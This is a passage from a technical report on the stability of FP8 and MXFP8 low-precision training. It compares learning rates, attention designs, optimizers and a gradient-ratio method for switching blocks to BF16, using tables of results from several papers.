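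| Learning rate | FP32 | MXFP8 |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.0001 | stable | stable |
| 0.0005 | 2 unstable runs | 6 unstable runs |
| 0.001 | unstable runs, faster recovery | unstable runs, slower recovery |

This supports the claim that FP8 has a narrower range of safe settings, though the networks were far simpler than language models.

Researchers can find good settings with little computation by tuning a small model first. Narayan and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay of their µnit Scaling design on models with layers 256 values wide. They then used the results, adjusted by a fixed rule, for FP8 models up to 20 times as wide. Each tuning run took about 1/400 of the computation that a run at full width would have taken. *u-μP* (2024), which describes a related design, reports that all its larger FP8 runs converged without a significant loss of quality.

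Still, the failure of Databricks' standard 13-billion-parameter model in FP8 is the kind of expensive surprise that Lee and colleagues warn about.

Sensitivity can also be a symptom of a fault in the recipe. Tang and colleagues varied the attention design of a 1.67-billion-parameter model, using two seeds for each version. The validation losses were:

| Attention design | 16-bit attention | FP8 attention with the fault | FP8 attention, corrected |
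|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 1.418 | 1.897 | 1.416 |
| No position information | 1.421 | 1.657 | 1.422 |
| No normalisation of queries and keys | 1.421 | diverged | 1.421 |
| Heads twice as wide | 1.414 | 2.071 | 1.415 |

The design hardly mattered with 16-bit attention, but with faulty FP8 attention it determined whether training produced a poor model or failed. Correcting the mismatch between the forward and backward passes removed almost all of this sensitivity, even though attention still ran in FP8.

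### Instability in block-scaled models

*Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* attributes the failures of its MXFP8 models to layer-normalisation weights and a small share of activations. In its language models, about 0.5% of activations ended up at the format's largest value, which erased the differences between them. The normalisation weights in the feed-forward layers and those for queries and keys sometimes had large, sudden overflows, while those before attention were mostly stable.

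The paper argues that these errors push the gradients in a consistent direction until training fails. Its evidence comes from training a simplified network in FP32 and again in MXFP8, then comparing the gradients at each step. Training tended to fail once the difference between the two gradients was about twice as large as the FP32 gradient. But the two networks' weights also drift apart during training, which changes the gradients too, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference was rounding error.

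Two changes made the language models stable: keeping activations in BF16, or using MXFP8 only in the forward pass. Across seven model sizes from 160 to 540 million parameters, the validation losses differed from BF16 by these amounts:

| Weights | Activations | Passes in MXFP8 | Difference from BF16, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| E4M3 | BF16 | both | −0.002 to 0.000 |
| E5M2 | BF16 | both | −0.001 to 0.112 |
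| E4M3 | E4M3 | forward only | −0.001 to 0.005 |
| E5M2 | E5M2 | forward only | 0.004 to 0.057 |

E4M3 weights with BF16 activations matched BF16 almost exactly, but this combination wouldn't speed up training on current GPUs because only one input to each multiplication is in FP8. The forward-only version would keep part of the speedup. If FP8 doubled the speed of the forward multiplication, all three multiplications together would run 1.2 times as fast. However, forward-only training wasn't completely reliable, since one E4M3 run elsewhere in the paper ended 0.187 nats above BF16.

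These fixes may also be more drastic than necessary, since NVIDIA's recipe trained stably with both passes in MXFP8.

The paper describes the GPT-2 runs that diverged in the tests by Lee and colleagues as FP8 runs, but they were BF16 runs.

### Does the optimizer matter?

Many developers have begun replacing Adam with Muon, which updates each weight matrix as a whole and evens out the update so that no single direction dominates. Muon doesn't store a second moment, the part of Adam that is hardest to keep in 8 bits. But each update requires extra matrix multiplications, which could make Muon sensitive to rounding in other ways.

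FP8 matrix multiplication saves about as much time with Muon as with AdamW, the usual version of Adam. In *Monarch-Muon* (2026), which tests a model with structured weight matrices, an FP8 recipe shortened each training step by 14% with Muon and 15% with AdamW.

Muon has also worked in long FP8 runs. Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026), in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, trained two mixture-of-experts models with Muon on a trillion tokens each, in BF16 and in MXFP8. They report a small loss gap but give no figure. MXFP8 scored higher on 15 of the 24 benchmark comparisons and lower on eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

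But when Tang and colleagues repeated their main comparison with Muon, the attention fault still made the model worse, and their correction still fixed it.

The optimizer matters much more when its own data is in FP8. Yu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *StoSignSGD*, trained GPT-2 with FP8 matrix multiplications, gradients and optimizer data, a set-up they describe as much more aggressive than industry practice:

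| Optimizer | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| AdamW | diverged |
| Muon | diverged |
| SignSGD | 3.546 |
| Lion | 3.460 |
| StoSignSGD | 3.418 |

The last three optimizers use only the sign of each update, so rounding errors in its size matter less. AdamW failed because values in its second moment became zero, a problem FP8-LM avoided by storing that moment in 16 bits. Yu and colleagues did not report a BF16 baseline, so the losses don't show how much FP8 reduced quality. Sign-based optimizers don't guarantee stability either, since Databricks' failed 13-billion-parameter model used Lion.

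### Changing precision during training

If FP8 is risky only at certain moments, a developer could switch to higher precision when signs of instability appear. Lee and colleagues suggest switching when sharpness rises, but timing matters. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, switching one simplified network to FP32 about 600 steps before it would have diverged prevented the divergence, but switching about 10 steps before only delayed it.

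Kong, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *GNMR*, automate the switch. For each transformer block, the software calculates the gradient norm-to-mean ratio:

GNMR = size of the block's current gradient / average size of its earlier gradients

A block becomes a candidate for BF16 when its ratio exceeds 1.5 in the first 2.5% of training steps, or 1.1 after that. If too many blocks qualify, the software picks those with the highest ratios, so that no more than a quarter of the layers run in BF16 at once. A block that has just switched remains a candidate for a short time, which prevents constant switching.

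Most of the paper's tests use other low-precision formats. Its one FP8 pre-training test used a 1.3-billion-parameter Llama model, trained on 13.1 billion tokens of general web text with E4M3 in the forward pass and E5M2 in the backward pass:

| Training | Validation perplexity | Gap from BF16, in nats | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 15.06 | | 1.294 |
| FP8 | 15.18 | 0.008 | 1.266 |
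| FP8 with GNMR | 15.10 | 0.003 | 1.264 |

GNMR closed about two thirds of the gap without slowing training. But the paper reports only one result for each version, and a difference of 0.005 nats could be due to chance in a run this short. Plain FP8 didn't diverge either, so the test doesn't show that GNMR can prevent a failure.

Under the scaling laws used earlier, the plain FP8 model would need about 5% more text to match BF16, but it trained only 2% faster. For this small model, reaching the same quality would therefore take longer in FP8 than in BF16. With GNMR, the model would need less than 2% more text, so the two formats would take roughly the same time. Larger models usually gain more speed from FP8, which leaves more time for extra training.
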